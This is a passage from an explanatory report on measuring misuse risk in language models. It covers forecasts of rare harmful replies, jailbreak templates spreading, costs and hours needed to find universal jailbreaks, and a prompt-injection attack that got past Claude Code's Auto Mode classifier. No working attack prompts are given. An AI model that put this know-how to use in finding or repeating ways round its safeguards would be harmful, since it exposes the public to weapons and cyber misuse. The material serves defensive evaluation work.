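The same line gives the behaviour frequency. In this example, about one prompt in 100,000 has an elicitation probability above 1.7%. To forecast aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment, using the measured probabilities for most prompts and the line for the most extreme ones.

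The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. For many kinds of data, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three families. One of them, the Gumbel family, produces a straight line on this plot. Jones and colleagues offer only a loose argument that language models should show Gumbel behaviour, based on an analogy with how smoothly models improve with more training, so the case for the method depends mostly on how accurate its forecasts are.

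### How accurate are the forecasts?

For their misuse tests, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each question, all from one set of instructions. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. These models date from 2024, so the accuracy figures may not carry over to current ones.

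In most experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, or a keyword within it, because sampling enough replies to every prompt would have taken too much compute. They then used small random sets of prompts to forecast results for much larger sets.

For misuse, 86% of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value. The table compares the method's average errors with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The errors are shown as factors, converted from the paper's logarithmic scale.

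| Quantity | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 times | 235 times |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 19 times | 330 times |

In the detailed results for worst-query risk, 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten. The average error was large enough that the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 100 on average. A developer who makes a single forecast can't tell which group it belongs to.

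The method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence. The method overestimates more often than it underestimates, and its overestimates grow as the forecast reaches further ahead.

A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real misuse. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and checked for the keyword anywhere in the reply. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with about 3 for assuming that the highest probability seen so far would remain the highest. Keyword matching is still imperfect, since the keyword could appear in a reply that gives no useful help.

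The forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. In one test, the team could generate many attacks with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. Following the forecast led to the better option 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the choice made more than a 100-fold difference.

In all these experiments, the "deployment" was a larger random sample from the same source as the test, with at most 1,000 times as many prompts. The results therefore support extrapolating from a few prompts to many from the same source, but not to prompts from other sources.

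### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

A model can give harmful help in many ways, so the probability of one fixed sentence is a poor substitute for the elicitation probability. But if the elicitation probability is one in 10,000, a team that measures it directly needs about 100,000 replies to see ten failures.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They keep the prompt fixed and make risky replies more common, whereas the earlier conversion tested risky demands more often. To do this, they weaken a pattern in the model's internal activity that is associated with refusing, then sample replies from the resulting unsafe version. They weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

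Suppose the unsafe version gives 100 harmful replies out of 500, and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimated elicitation probability is 100/500 divided by 2,000, or one in 10,000. The team would have had only a 5% chance of seeing any failure in 500 ordinary replies.

The weights can vary wildly if the unsafe version differs too much from the original. Angell and colleagues search for a version that differs just enough, for example by using the unsafe version for only the first few words and the original model for the rest. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary replies with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

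That comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates. For one request to Phi-4, the method estimated a probability of about five in a trillion, which is far too small to check with 10,000 ordinary replies. The method also requires access to the model's internals, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single-turn requests to models that don't reason before answering.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, studied even rarer events, some with a probability of one in a billion, by choosing ones whose true probabilities they could establish independently. Their method trains an altered copy of the model to produce the event more often, and needs no examples of the event to start. For one family of events rarer than one in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. On GPT-2,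 95% of repeated estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. They tested only two small models, GPT-2 and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, because checking the estimates takes so much sampling.

The method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) searches for rare replies by repeatedly changing existing ones. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, the method found no events less likely than about one in 100,000.

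Liu and colleagues estimate the failure rate without building an unsafe version of the model. Their algorithm pauses the original model partway through writing many replies and groups the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end in failure. It copies those that seem more likely to fail, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that the total probability stays the same. The estimate is correct on average however the algorithm groups the replies, although poor grouping makes it noisier.

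Both Angell and colleagues and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggest that better estimates could replace the fixed sentences in the forecast by Jones and colleagues. More accurate inputs would remove one source of error, but the forecast would still depend on which prompts the team had sampled.

### When deployment prompts differ from test prompts

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and acknowledge that they didn't study what happens otherwise. Small differences in wording can greatly change the risk of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues asked another model for 25 plain rewordings of each harmful request, with no attempt at a jailbreak. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply within 100 samples to 11% of the originals and 61% of the riskiest rewordings. For Phi-4,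 the shares were 5% and 31%.

They also used risk estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst-query risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This is an easy version of the problem because they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups, and the second group was only a little over twice the size of the first. The result shows that the method can predict the risk from new wordings of familiar requests.

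In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested Jones and colleagues' forecasting method on 85,601 real WildChat prompts marked as toxic. For each prompt, they calculated the probability that each of 11 models would begin its reply with an offensive word. Forecasts from 44 prompts were too low for every model. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true worst-query risk was 5 to 246 times the forecast.

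Both sets of prompts came from the same pool, so the forecast can fail even when its central assumption holds. But 44 prompts is a small sample, and choosing the worst deployment size for each model makes the errors look larger. In a separate analysis with a similar offensive-word score, the average forecast was too low when made from 1,000 prompts but too high when made from 5,000 or 25,000, so a developer can't correct for such errors with a fixed safety margin.

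Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three causes. Random noise in the ten highest scores usually makes the forecast too high. A tail that is curved rather than straight can push it either way. A rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test makes it too low, and fitting the line more carefully can't fix that. If one prompt in 10,000 uses a particularly effective trick, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing it, while a deployment of 100,000 prompts will contain about ten examples.

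Schwarzer and Niekum tested what happens when the test and deployment distributions differ, using a game in which a small model has to keep a password secret. The attacks came from several families of jailbreak template, plus a few prompts optimised by a computer search. When the test and deployment sets had the same mix of attacks, the average squared error was 3.08 on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to missing by a factor of about 60. When the test set contained only the mildest family and the deployment set contained the others, the squared error rose to 13.83, or a factor of about 5,000.

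Test prompts that resemble real traffic overall can still miss rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases. The proof adds very risky prompts to one distribution, too few to affect the overall comparison but enough to appear in a large deployment.

If a developer knows that prompts above any high level of risk are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, they can allow for the difference by forecasting for ten times as many prompts. But establishing that limit requires knowledge of the risky prompts, which the test is least likely to contain.

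Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its risks follow the line more closely. In the password game, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks much less likely. It worked about as well when the test and deployment prompts came from different families, but the training had included samples from both, so the experiment doesn't show that it would help with a kind of attack nobody had anticipated.

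### Forecasts from a template generator

A program that fills templates with goals can produce as many prompts as a forecast needs, but it also determines what the forecast measures. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated prompts from the vocabulary of a small language model and estimated how often other models would respond with extremely long or repetitive text. Changing the small model changed the estimates by up to a factor of about 100. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated probability of extreme repetition was 5.0% with one small model and 0.09% with another.

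Both figures are correct, because they describe different populations of prompts. Eshra and colleagues recommend using one generator to compare models and warn against reading the results as "estimates of deployment prevalence". Their study didn't cover misuse, but their reasoning also applies to a jailbreak suite.

Suppose the red team with the ten invented templates builds a generator that inserts new goals into them. The team measures 1,000 prompts and forecasts a worst-query risk of 1.7% over 100,000 prompts. The invented service described earlier receives 100 templated requests a day, so it would take almost three years to receive 100,000. Over the same period, it would also receive 900,000 plain harmful requests and about 10 billion other conversations, none of which the forecast covers. Even for the templated requests, the forecast holds only if users choose the same templates as the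 red team, in the same proportions, and fill them with similar goals.

The templates also make the ten highest scores less informative. If all ten prompts use template A, the line mostly describes how template A's success varies from goal to goal. It contains almost no information about an eleventh template, even if the generator produces many more prompts.

A forecast for ordinary use should start from a random sample of real conversations. Jones and colleagues suggest using past queries or a small beta test, then continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release to update the forecast. This would reveal gradual changes in what people ask, but it could miss a rare kind of prompt until somebody sends it.

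Attackers don't choose their prompts at random, and they learn from the replies. Someone who finds the prompt with a 1.7% elicitation probability can send it 100 times, which gives about an 80% chance of at least one success. They can also use each refusal to write a better prompt.

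## Attackers who adapt: measuring effort to breach

A fixed operational profile suits accidents, because the people who have them aren't looking for failures. Someone who asks a clumsy question about medicine doses doesn't know that the chatbot will get it wrong, and wouldn't ask more often if they did. Attackers, however, keep the prompts that work and may post the best one where thousands of people can copy it, which shifts the mix of prompts towards those the system handles worst.

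### When a working template spreads

In the hypothetical service, ten of the 1,000 harmful requests a day used template A, and about 16.5 of the 1,000 succeeded. Suppose template A's share rises from 1% to 50% while the total number of harmful requests stays the same.

| Kind of harmful request | Success rate | Requests before | Failures before | Requests after | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
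| Plain | 0.5% | 900 | 4.5 | 450 | 2.3 |
| One of the nine weaker templates | 4.4% | 90 | 4.0 | 50 | 2.2 |
| Template A | 80% | 10 | 8.0 | 500 | 400.0 |
| All harmful requests | | 1,000 | 16.5 | 1,000 | 404.5 |

Failures rise nearly 25-fold with no change to the model, and a red team that reran its suite would still measure an ASR of 12%. The ASR was about seven times the failure rate among harmful requests, but that rate has risen to 40%, so the ASR is now less than a third of it.

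Template A's 80% success rate was a better warning than the 12%. If every attacker copied the best known template, the failure rate among harmful requests would approach 80%, whatever the other nine templates scored.

Real attackers may not copy so efficiently. In the WildChat logs, the most widely used of seven known jailbreak prompts was the least successful. The developer may have blocked the famous prompts first, or people may copy famous prompts without checking whether they still work. Either way, a jump to 50% is an extreme case.

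The damage also depends on how long the template keeps working. At the new level, the service has 388 more failures a day than before, which adds up to about 5,400 extra failures if a patch takes two weeks to arrive. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper report that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

### Effort in place of time

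Reliability engineers noticed this problem long before chatbots. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) asked what would have to change for reliability theory to cover attacks. Security ratings at the time, such as the levels in the US Defense Department's "Orange Book", graded a system mainly by the safeguards its designers had put in. A higher level didn't guarantee better resistance to attack in use, and it gave no estimate of how often somebody would break in.

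Much of reliability theory carries over to security. A security breach corresponds to a failure, and a vulnerability to a fault. Inputs come from attackers as well as ordinary users. Time is harder to carry over, because years without a breach are no evidence that a system is secure if nobody attacked it.

Littlewood and colleagues therefore proposed replacing time with effort, meaning whatever the attacker spends: money, hours, skill, or practice on a similar system at home. Some effort takes almost no time at all, such as offering an employee a bribe. If E is the effort an attacker spends before the next breach, the security function is:

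R(e) = P(E > e)

R(e) is the probability that the system withstands an attack of effort e. Suppose, with invented numbers, that R is 90% at 10 hours and 30% at 100 hours. An attacker with a free weekend will probably fail, but one with a free month will probably get in. The average of E is the mean effort to breach, the counterpart of a machine's mean time to failure.

To estimate the number of breaches per year, an owner also needs to know how much effort attackers will put in over the year. Littlewood and colleagues deliberately left that out. Attackers' total effort depends on who they are and what they want, whereas resistance to a given effort is closer to being a property of the system. This is the same distinction as the one between how little effort it takes to make a system fail and how often it fails.

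The first attacker's effort is a poor predictor of the second attacker's. If somebody spends 40 hours inventing a template and then posts it, the next person can use it in a minute. Littlewood and colleagues expected such clusters, in which many breaches follow the first one with little effort, and they defined E as the effort to the first breach through each vulnerability. Effort to breach can therefore fall from high to almost zero within a day, so a published figure needs a date.

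### Questions that the 1993 proposal left open

Littlewood and colleagues called their work tentative and listed open questions, including whether an attacker who has failed for 50 hours is any closer to success. For ordinary software, engineers often assume that how long a program has already run doesn't affect its chance of failing in the next hour. Attackers probably try their best ideas first, which would make success less likely as they go on, but they also learn from failed attempts, which would make it more likely. The two effects might roughly cancel out, but only data could show whether they do.

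It was also unclear whether unlimited effort always succeeds. If some systems can never be broken, their mean effort to breach is infinite, and the average over all systems is meaningless.

Combining several attackers is harder still. If attackers succeed independently and purely at random, only their total effort matters:

R(e₁, …, eₙ) = exp(−λ(e₁ + … + eₙ))

Here λ is the rate of breaches per unit of effort. On this assumption, 1,000 people who each spend an hour are as dangerous as one person who spends 1,000 hours. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that this was reasonable. 1,000 beginners pasting the same old jailbreak prompt are surely less of a threat than one expert working for six months, unless the beginners share what they learn.

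Failed attacks can also have value. An attacker who has ruled out most of the possible passwords hasn't broken in, but can sell that information to the next attacker. The number of breaches would stay the same even though the effort needed to break in had shrunk.

Littlewood and colleagues thought that security would never have a fixed operational profile, since attackers invent inputs that nobody had imagined and abandon those that stop working. But they also wondered whether they were exaggerating the difference between attacks and accidents. Natural events can be surprising too, and to the system's owner an unforeseen attack looks much like an unforeseen accident. On that view, probability is still the right way to describe security, and only the details of the models need care.

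Littlewood and colleagues suggested letting "tame" attackers loose on a real system and recording how much effort they used. Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues (1994), in *On measurement of operational security*, describe a pilot experiment to test whether collecting such data was feasible. A pilot can't establish the shape of R(e), and the usual objection to quantified security is that its formulas rely on assumptions from reliability theory that nobody has checked against attackers. Littlewood and colleagues raised that objection to an earlier probabilistic model, whose independence assumptions they called "suspect". The objection is strong against any precise forecast of breaches, but much weaker against simply measuring the effort a breach takes, which red teams have begun to do.

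### What it costs to break current models

The simplest measure of effort is the number of attempts. In the prompt-injection test of Opus 5 mentioned earlier, attackers got through 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, which gives one point on a security function, R(15 attempts) = 98%. Attempts are easy to count, but Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues object in *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) that a success rate at a fixed number of queries ignores differences in the computing that attacks need, which can vary by orders of magnitude.

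FAR.AI measures effort in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer composed another 500. In July 2026, the team ran all 1,500 against four models in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of a domain's 72 harmful requests.

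Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average of $278. Neither set of attacks produced any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts and averages include any jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. The random search found none for biology on any of the four models.

This average divides the cost of the whole campaign by the number of jailbreaks found, but most attackers need only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what a single attacker would spend before the first success, adjusting for jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other. A careful attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and goes on to a full test of about 100 more only if at least half succeed, while a careless one gives every candidate the full test.

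| Model and attacker | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, careful | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5, careless | $719 | over $14,200 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, careful | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, careless | $3,300 | over $14,200 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |
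| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, either | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, while the table gives $206 and $954. All three figures are for the same model and the same attacks, but they are based on different assumptions about how attackers spend their money. The ranking of the models changes less under these assumptions than the dollar figures do.

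The repeated $14,200 is a statistical floor. By the 3/n bound, if none of 1,000 random combinations works, the share that would work is probably below about 0.3%, so an attacker drawing from the same pool should expect to try more than 300. A larger test with no successes would have given a higher floor, so the figure reflects the size of FAR.AI's test as well as the strength of the models. It can't show which of the two strongest models is harder to break.

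Judge errors probably make the weaker models look better than they are. In a sample of 600 responses, FAR.AI's automated judge missed 23.6% of the successes that people confirmed and wrongly counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful attacks as successes. At those rates, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% bar. Missed successes are a less likely explanation for the zeros. When people checked 200 random attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, predecessors of the two strongest models, they confirmed no successes.

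The attacker's skill changes the price much more. Of the expert's 500 attacks, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. An attacker who knows what the expert knows might succeed on the first or second try. The dollar figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they exclude the cost of building it.

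Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that use the target's replies to search for a better prompt, which is the study's main gap for an account of attackers who adapt. They describe such methods as powerful but often more complex and expensive, and plan to add them later. Until then, the study's cost to break a model applies only to an attacker who follows a fixed procedure.

### Hours of expert time

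The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reports effort in hours. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk by the institute's Xander Davies, reports a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

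The improvement was uneven. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, while getting other harmful content took ten minutes. Davies attributed the gains to developers' effort and investment, and saw no evidence that models had become harder to jailbreak mainly because they had gotten smarter. The institute's testers had still jailbroken every model they tried.

FAR.AI's dollar figures omit the expert's time, which hours measure. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, seven hours would cost $700 before any charge for using the model. But the institute's testers are far more skilled than most attackers, and one team's time to first success on one model is a single draw from the distribution of E. Another team could take two hours or twenty. Measuring R(e) properly would take many teams, each starting fresh, with failures recorded as well as successes.

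An attacker who gives up on one model after seven hours can also switch to another that takes ten minutes to breach. The risk to the public may therefore depend on the effort needed to breach the least protected model that is capable enough to help. A developer that doubles the effort needed to breach its model may mostly move attackers to a competitor's.

### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands on a user's computer. In its Auto Mode, a classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look dangerous, so the user doesn't have to approve every step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for switching this mode on by default in August, including a prompt-injection test the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs.

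Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Auto Mode. Attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of OpenAI's Codex succeeded 5.83% of the time.

Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in Auto Mode. Willison (2026), a blogger who follows prompt injection, relays a success rate of 80%. Crosley gives the counts behind that rate in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Two variants succeeded in three of five tries, and another succeeded in four of five. Rehberger cautioned that the samples were small. The 95% confidence interval for four successes in five tries runs from about 28% to over 99%, so even its lower bound is well above zero.

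The two results are compatible. If the 720 runs were independent, zero successes would give a 95% upper bound of 3/720, or about 0.4%. That bound is too tight, because ten runs of one scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Counting each scenario as one test gives 3/72, or about 4%. The 0.4% bound is reasonable for repeated runs of these 72 attacks, but the 4% bound is better for new scenarios from the same source.

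Both bounds assume that future attacks are drawn the same way as past ones, so neither covers an attack that Trajectory Labs would never have written. Rehberger was looking for an attack that would get through, whereas Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to the newer models.

A random sample of attacks wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose 1% of all possible attacks work 80% of the time and the rest never work. The average success rate is 0.8%, well within the 4% bound, and a random sample of 72 has a 48% chance of including none of the ones that work. The bound limits only the average success rate across attacks, so an attacker who finds one that works and uses it every time will still succeed 80% of the time.

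The 720 attempts are also weak evidence about Auto Mode itself. With the extra safeguards switched off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, which would be two successes in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models. A fall from two to zero could easily be luck, so this test suite can barely detect whether Auto Mode is on.

Anthropic also published evidence that is more informative about the classifier and less favorable to it. Apollo Research, a safety testing company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate study, the classifier blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands, while 1,053 paid testers who saw the same kind of command caught 13.6%. Auto Mode may well be safer than a person clicking "approve" and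 still let a determined attacker through.

According to Crosley, Anthropic told Rehberger that Auto Mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and that the real boundary is isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network access. The announcement also warned that Auto Mode doesn't eliminate risk. That position is reasonable, but it would be hard to infer from "0 of 720" alone.

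### From effort to expected harm

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether the measured effort is enough. Seven hours of work might deter a bored teenager but not someone who has planned an attack for a year. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find out using a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level.

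Their hypothetical developer pays a red team to get answers to a set of harmful requests that represents a dangerous project. It records how many requests each tester gets answered and how long they spend evading safeguards. The testers may use any wording, search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them with a cash budget. If a tester would have lost an account in real use, the developer adds extra time to their score. The result is E(r), the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests.

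An "uplift model" converts this time into harm. For any given situation, the expected harm per year is:

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of people who attempt the project each year, D is the damage if one succeeds, f(t) describes how much time they are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The integral is the average chance of success per attempt. Safeguards enter through p(t). Someone who makes Q requests a day to an unprotected model needs r/Q days for r requests. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days, so:

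p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people a year attempt a project and each gives up after 100 days. A success causes $1 billion of damage. Each useful day of work needs one request, and evading the safeguards adds a day and a half per request. Each attacker then gets 40 useful days out of 100.

| Situation | Useful days with the assistant | Chance of success | Expected damage a year |
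|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | none | 0.8% | $80 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 100 | 5% | $500 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 40 | 1% | $100 million |

The assistant adds $420 million of expected damage a year without safeguards and $20 million with them. A developer could compare the $20 million with a damage limit set in advance, but couldn't compare an attack success rate with that limit.

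Of these inputs, red-teaming supplies only the time spent evading safeguards. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the attackers' patience, the damage, and the chance of success without an assistant. They also use tests of the model's abilities to estimate how much an unprotected version would help. An error in the number of attempts or the damage changes the answer in proportion, so an estimate of attempts that is ten times too low makes the added harm ten times too low. An error in the chance of success without an assistant can have a disproportionate effect, because the calculation subtracts two similar numbers. If that chance were 0.6% instead of 0.8%, the harm added by the protected assistant would double to $40 million.

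Clymer and colleagues call it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false. A developer can choose assumptions that err on the side of caution, but they warn that too much caution would make the evaluation produce false alarms. One could fairly object that a dollar figure looks more scientific than the guesses behind it. They answer that an uncertain model is generally better than none. It at least makes the guesses visible, so a critic can dispute the assumption of ten attempts a year instead of arguing about whether an AI model is "safe".

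The model's attackers are novices with less than $30,000 to spend. FAR.AI's floor of $14,200 is within that budget, so they might still be able to breach a model that "held" in FAR.AI's test, although a novice would also need the software.

The assumption that attempts are independent fits template attacks least. When somebody posts a universal jailbreak, E(r) drops sharply for everyone at once, and the invented assistant adds $420 million a year instead of $20 million. Clymer and colleagues address this by simulating a sudden, complete loss of the safeguards. In their example, the estimated risk takes three months to cross the limit, because attackers still need a long time to finish their projects. A developer that keeps its red team working after release, watches for new jailbreaks, and fixes the safeguards or restricts access within a month would stay below the limit.

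That simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic. It also assumes that causing harm takes weeks of work and many requests. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make where a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. If one reply from template A were enough, a one-month grace period at 388 extra failures a day would allow more than 11,000 such replies.

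## How to report discovery and frequency separately

The safety case in the previous section required estimates of how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards, how many people try, and how much harm a success causes. A developer staffing an incident team needs to know the number of failures per day. A single ASR provides none of these. Testers could provide more of them by publishing a discovery report on whether someone can make the system fail and how much effort that takes, and a separate frequency report on how often it fails in use.

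### What current tests publish

Safety results have no standard format. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, and developers and researchers had used only 12 of them on leading models by March 2024. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between models. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a common way to rate the severity of jailbreaks, much as the CVSS system rates software flaws.

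The table compares six current publications. The system card is OpenAI's for GPT-5.6.

| Publication | Goals | What the figure counts | Judging | Do attackers adapt? | Link to real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, misuse benchmarks | Help with chemical or biological weapons | Chance of a "break" within one attempt | Whether the safeguards hold | Attacks come from contests in which people adapt | Rate is per attack, not per conversation |
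| Artificial Analysis, safety index | Widely condemned harms, plus harmless requests of the same types | Weighted average of refusals and helpful answers | Refusal or compliance | One of five tests uses common adversarial techniques | Simulates a motivated attacker |
| Oathout and colleagues, cyber misuse | Eight kinds of attacker capability | Share of 1,849 single-turn prompts | A language model looks for offensive content specific enough to act on | Fixed prompts using 20 tactics | Notes that most people who ask are defenders |
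| GPT-5.6 system card | Disallowed content by type | Share of hard prompts, and share of simulated replies | An automated judge labels replies | No | Simulation starts from real conversations |
| MLCommons jailbreak benchmark | 264 requests in 11 hazard categories | Share of single responses | Several language models, tuned on human labels | Settings tuned on three models, then fixed | Goals are not a random sample of each hazard |
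| FAR.AI leaderboard | 72 requests in each of five domains | Cost of a jailbreak that works on 75% of a domain | Judge misses 23.6% of successes and wrongly flags 2.3% of failed attacks | No | Prices an attacker's effort |

Only the system card has separate figures for discovery and frequency. Both are useful because they don't always change together. For gore, failures rose on hard prompts, but there was no detectable rise in the simulation.

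Gray Swan clearly states that its chemical benchmark gives the chance of a break within one attempt, which is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. But someone trying to make a weapon would try more than once, and a single-attempt rate doesn't show how much repeated attempts would help.

The company's November 2026 contest is more informative because its results include counts of people as well as attempts. The 4,508 red-teamers sent 5.7 million messages, of which 157,308 (2.8%) broke a model. Only 1,179 entrants (26%) ever succeeded, but they averaged 133 breaks each. Contestants differ from criminals, and some who failed may have given up early. Still, the 2.8% rate combines people who know how to break a model with people who don't, and the large difference between them matters for estimating who could cause harm.

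Judge error is the figure readers most need alongside the attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting it separately for each system tested and, where relevant, for each jailbreak method. For example, readers can see from FAR.AI's published error rates that its test probably understates how easy the weaker models are to break.

Buyers may object that they have no time for six columns and want one number. Artificial Analysis gives them one, which combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones and puts more weight on refusals. Including harmless requests is sensible, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come top. But a combined score can hide the difference a buyer cares about. Suppose, with invented weights and scores, that refusals count twice as much as helpful answers:

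| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 99% | 93 |
| Y | 97% | 85% | 93 |

Model X complies with more than three times as many harmful requests as model Y, but model Y refuses 15 times as many harmless ones, so a bank and a homework helper should probably use different models.

A single discovery figure has a similar problem. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models for Cisco with single prompts and with longer conversations, and found that using both changed how the models ranked. Buyers can handle this by asking for the one number that fits their decision. A travel company could ask for failures per million conversations in a trial on its own site. An agency worried about deliberate misuse could ask what the first success costs an attacker.

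### The discovery report

A discovery report should let a reader work out who could repeat the attack, with what resources, and what the testers would have missed. The following invented entries show how the team with the ten English templates and 100 goals might fill one in.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model and access | Anyone with an ordinary chat account; English, one turn, no tools |
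| System, version and date | Consumer chat service, version 4.1, all filters on, 3 November 2026 |
| Budget | 1,000 prompts with one reply each; 40 staff hours and $20 in model fees |
| Did the attackers adapt? | No; nobody changed a template after a refusal |
| Judge | Catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies |
| Best template | 80 of 100 goals (95% interval 71% to 87%), or about 88% after correcting for judge error |
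| Any template | 85 of 100 goals (77% to 91%) before correction |
| Distinct failure families | One clear family, template A; the other 40 flags may all be false |
| Most severe success | Template A succeeded on six of ten goals about mass-casualty weapons |
| Effort to breach | One or two attempts for someone who has template A; effort to invent it not measured |
| Coverage | 40 of 2,000 cells and 85 of 304 pairs |
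| Mutation score | Three of five; missed the non-English filter and the limits on tool use |
| Past regressions | Not tested |

The overall ASR of 12% is left out because the team could lower it just by adding templates that don't work. The intervals for the best template and for success with any template describe how these ten templates would do on similar goals, and don't cover templates that nobody has written yet.

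The last three rows matter most when the results are good. If next month's version blocks template A and every other prompt in the suite, readers can still see from the coverage row that nobody tested Swahili, tools or a second turn, and from the mutation score that the suite failed to detect the loss of two safeguards.

The adaptation row may change a reader's interpretation more than any other row. For Anthropic's result of zero successes in 720 attempts, it would have read "tuned on an older model, not adapted to these", which would have made the later attack on Opus 5 less surprising. A team with the resources should run the fixed suite, then give a skilled person two days to improve on it, and report the two results separately. The first result can be compared between versions, and the second gives a better idea of what a determined attacker would find.

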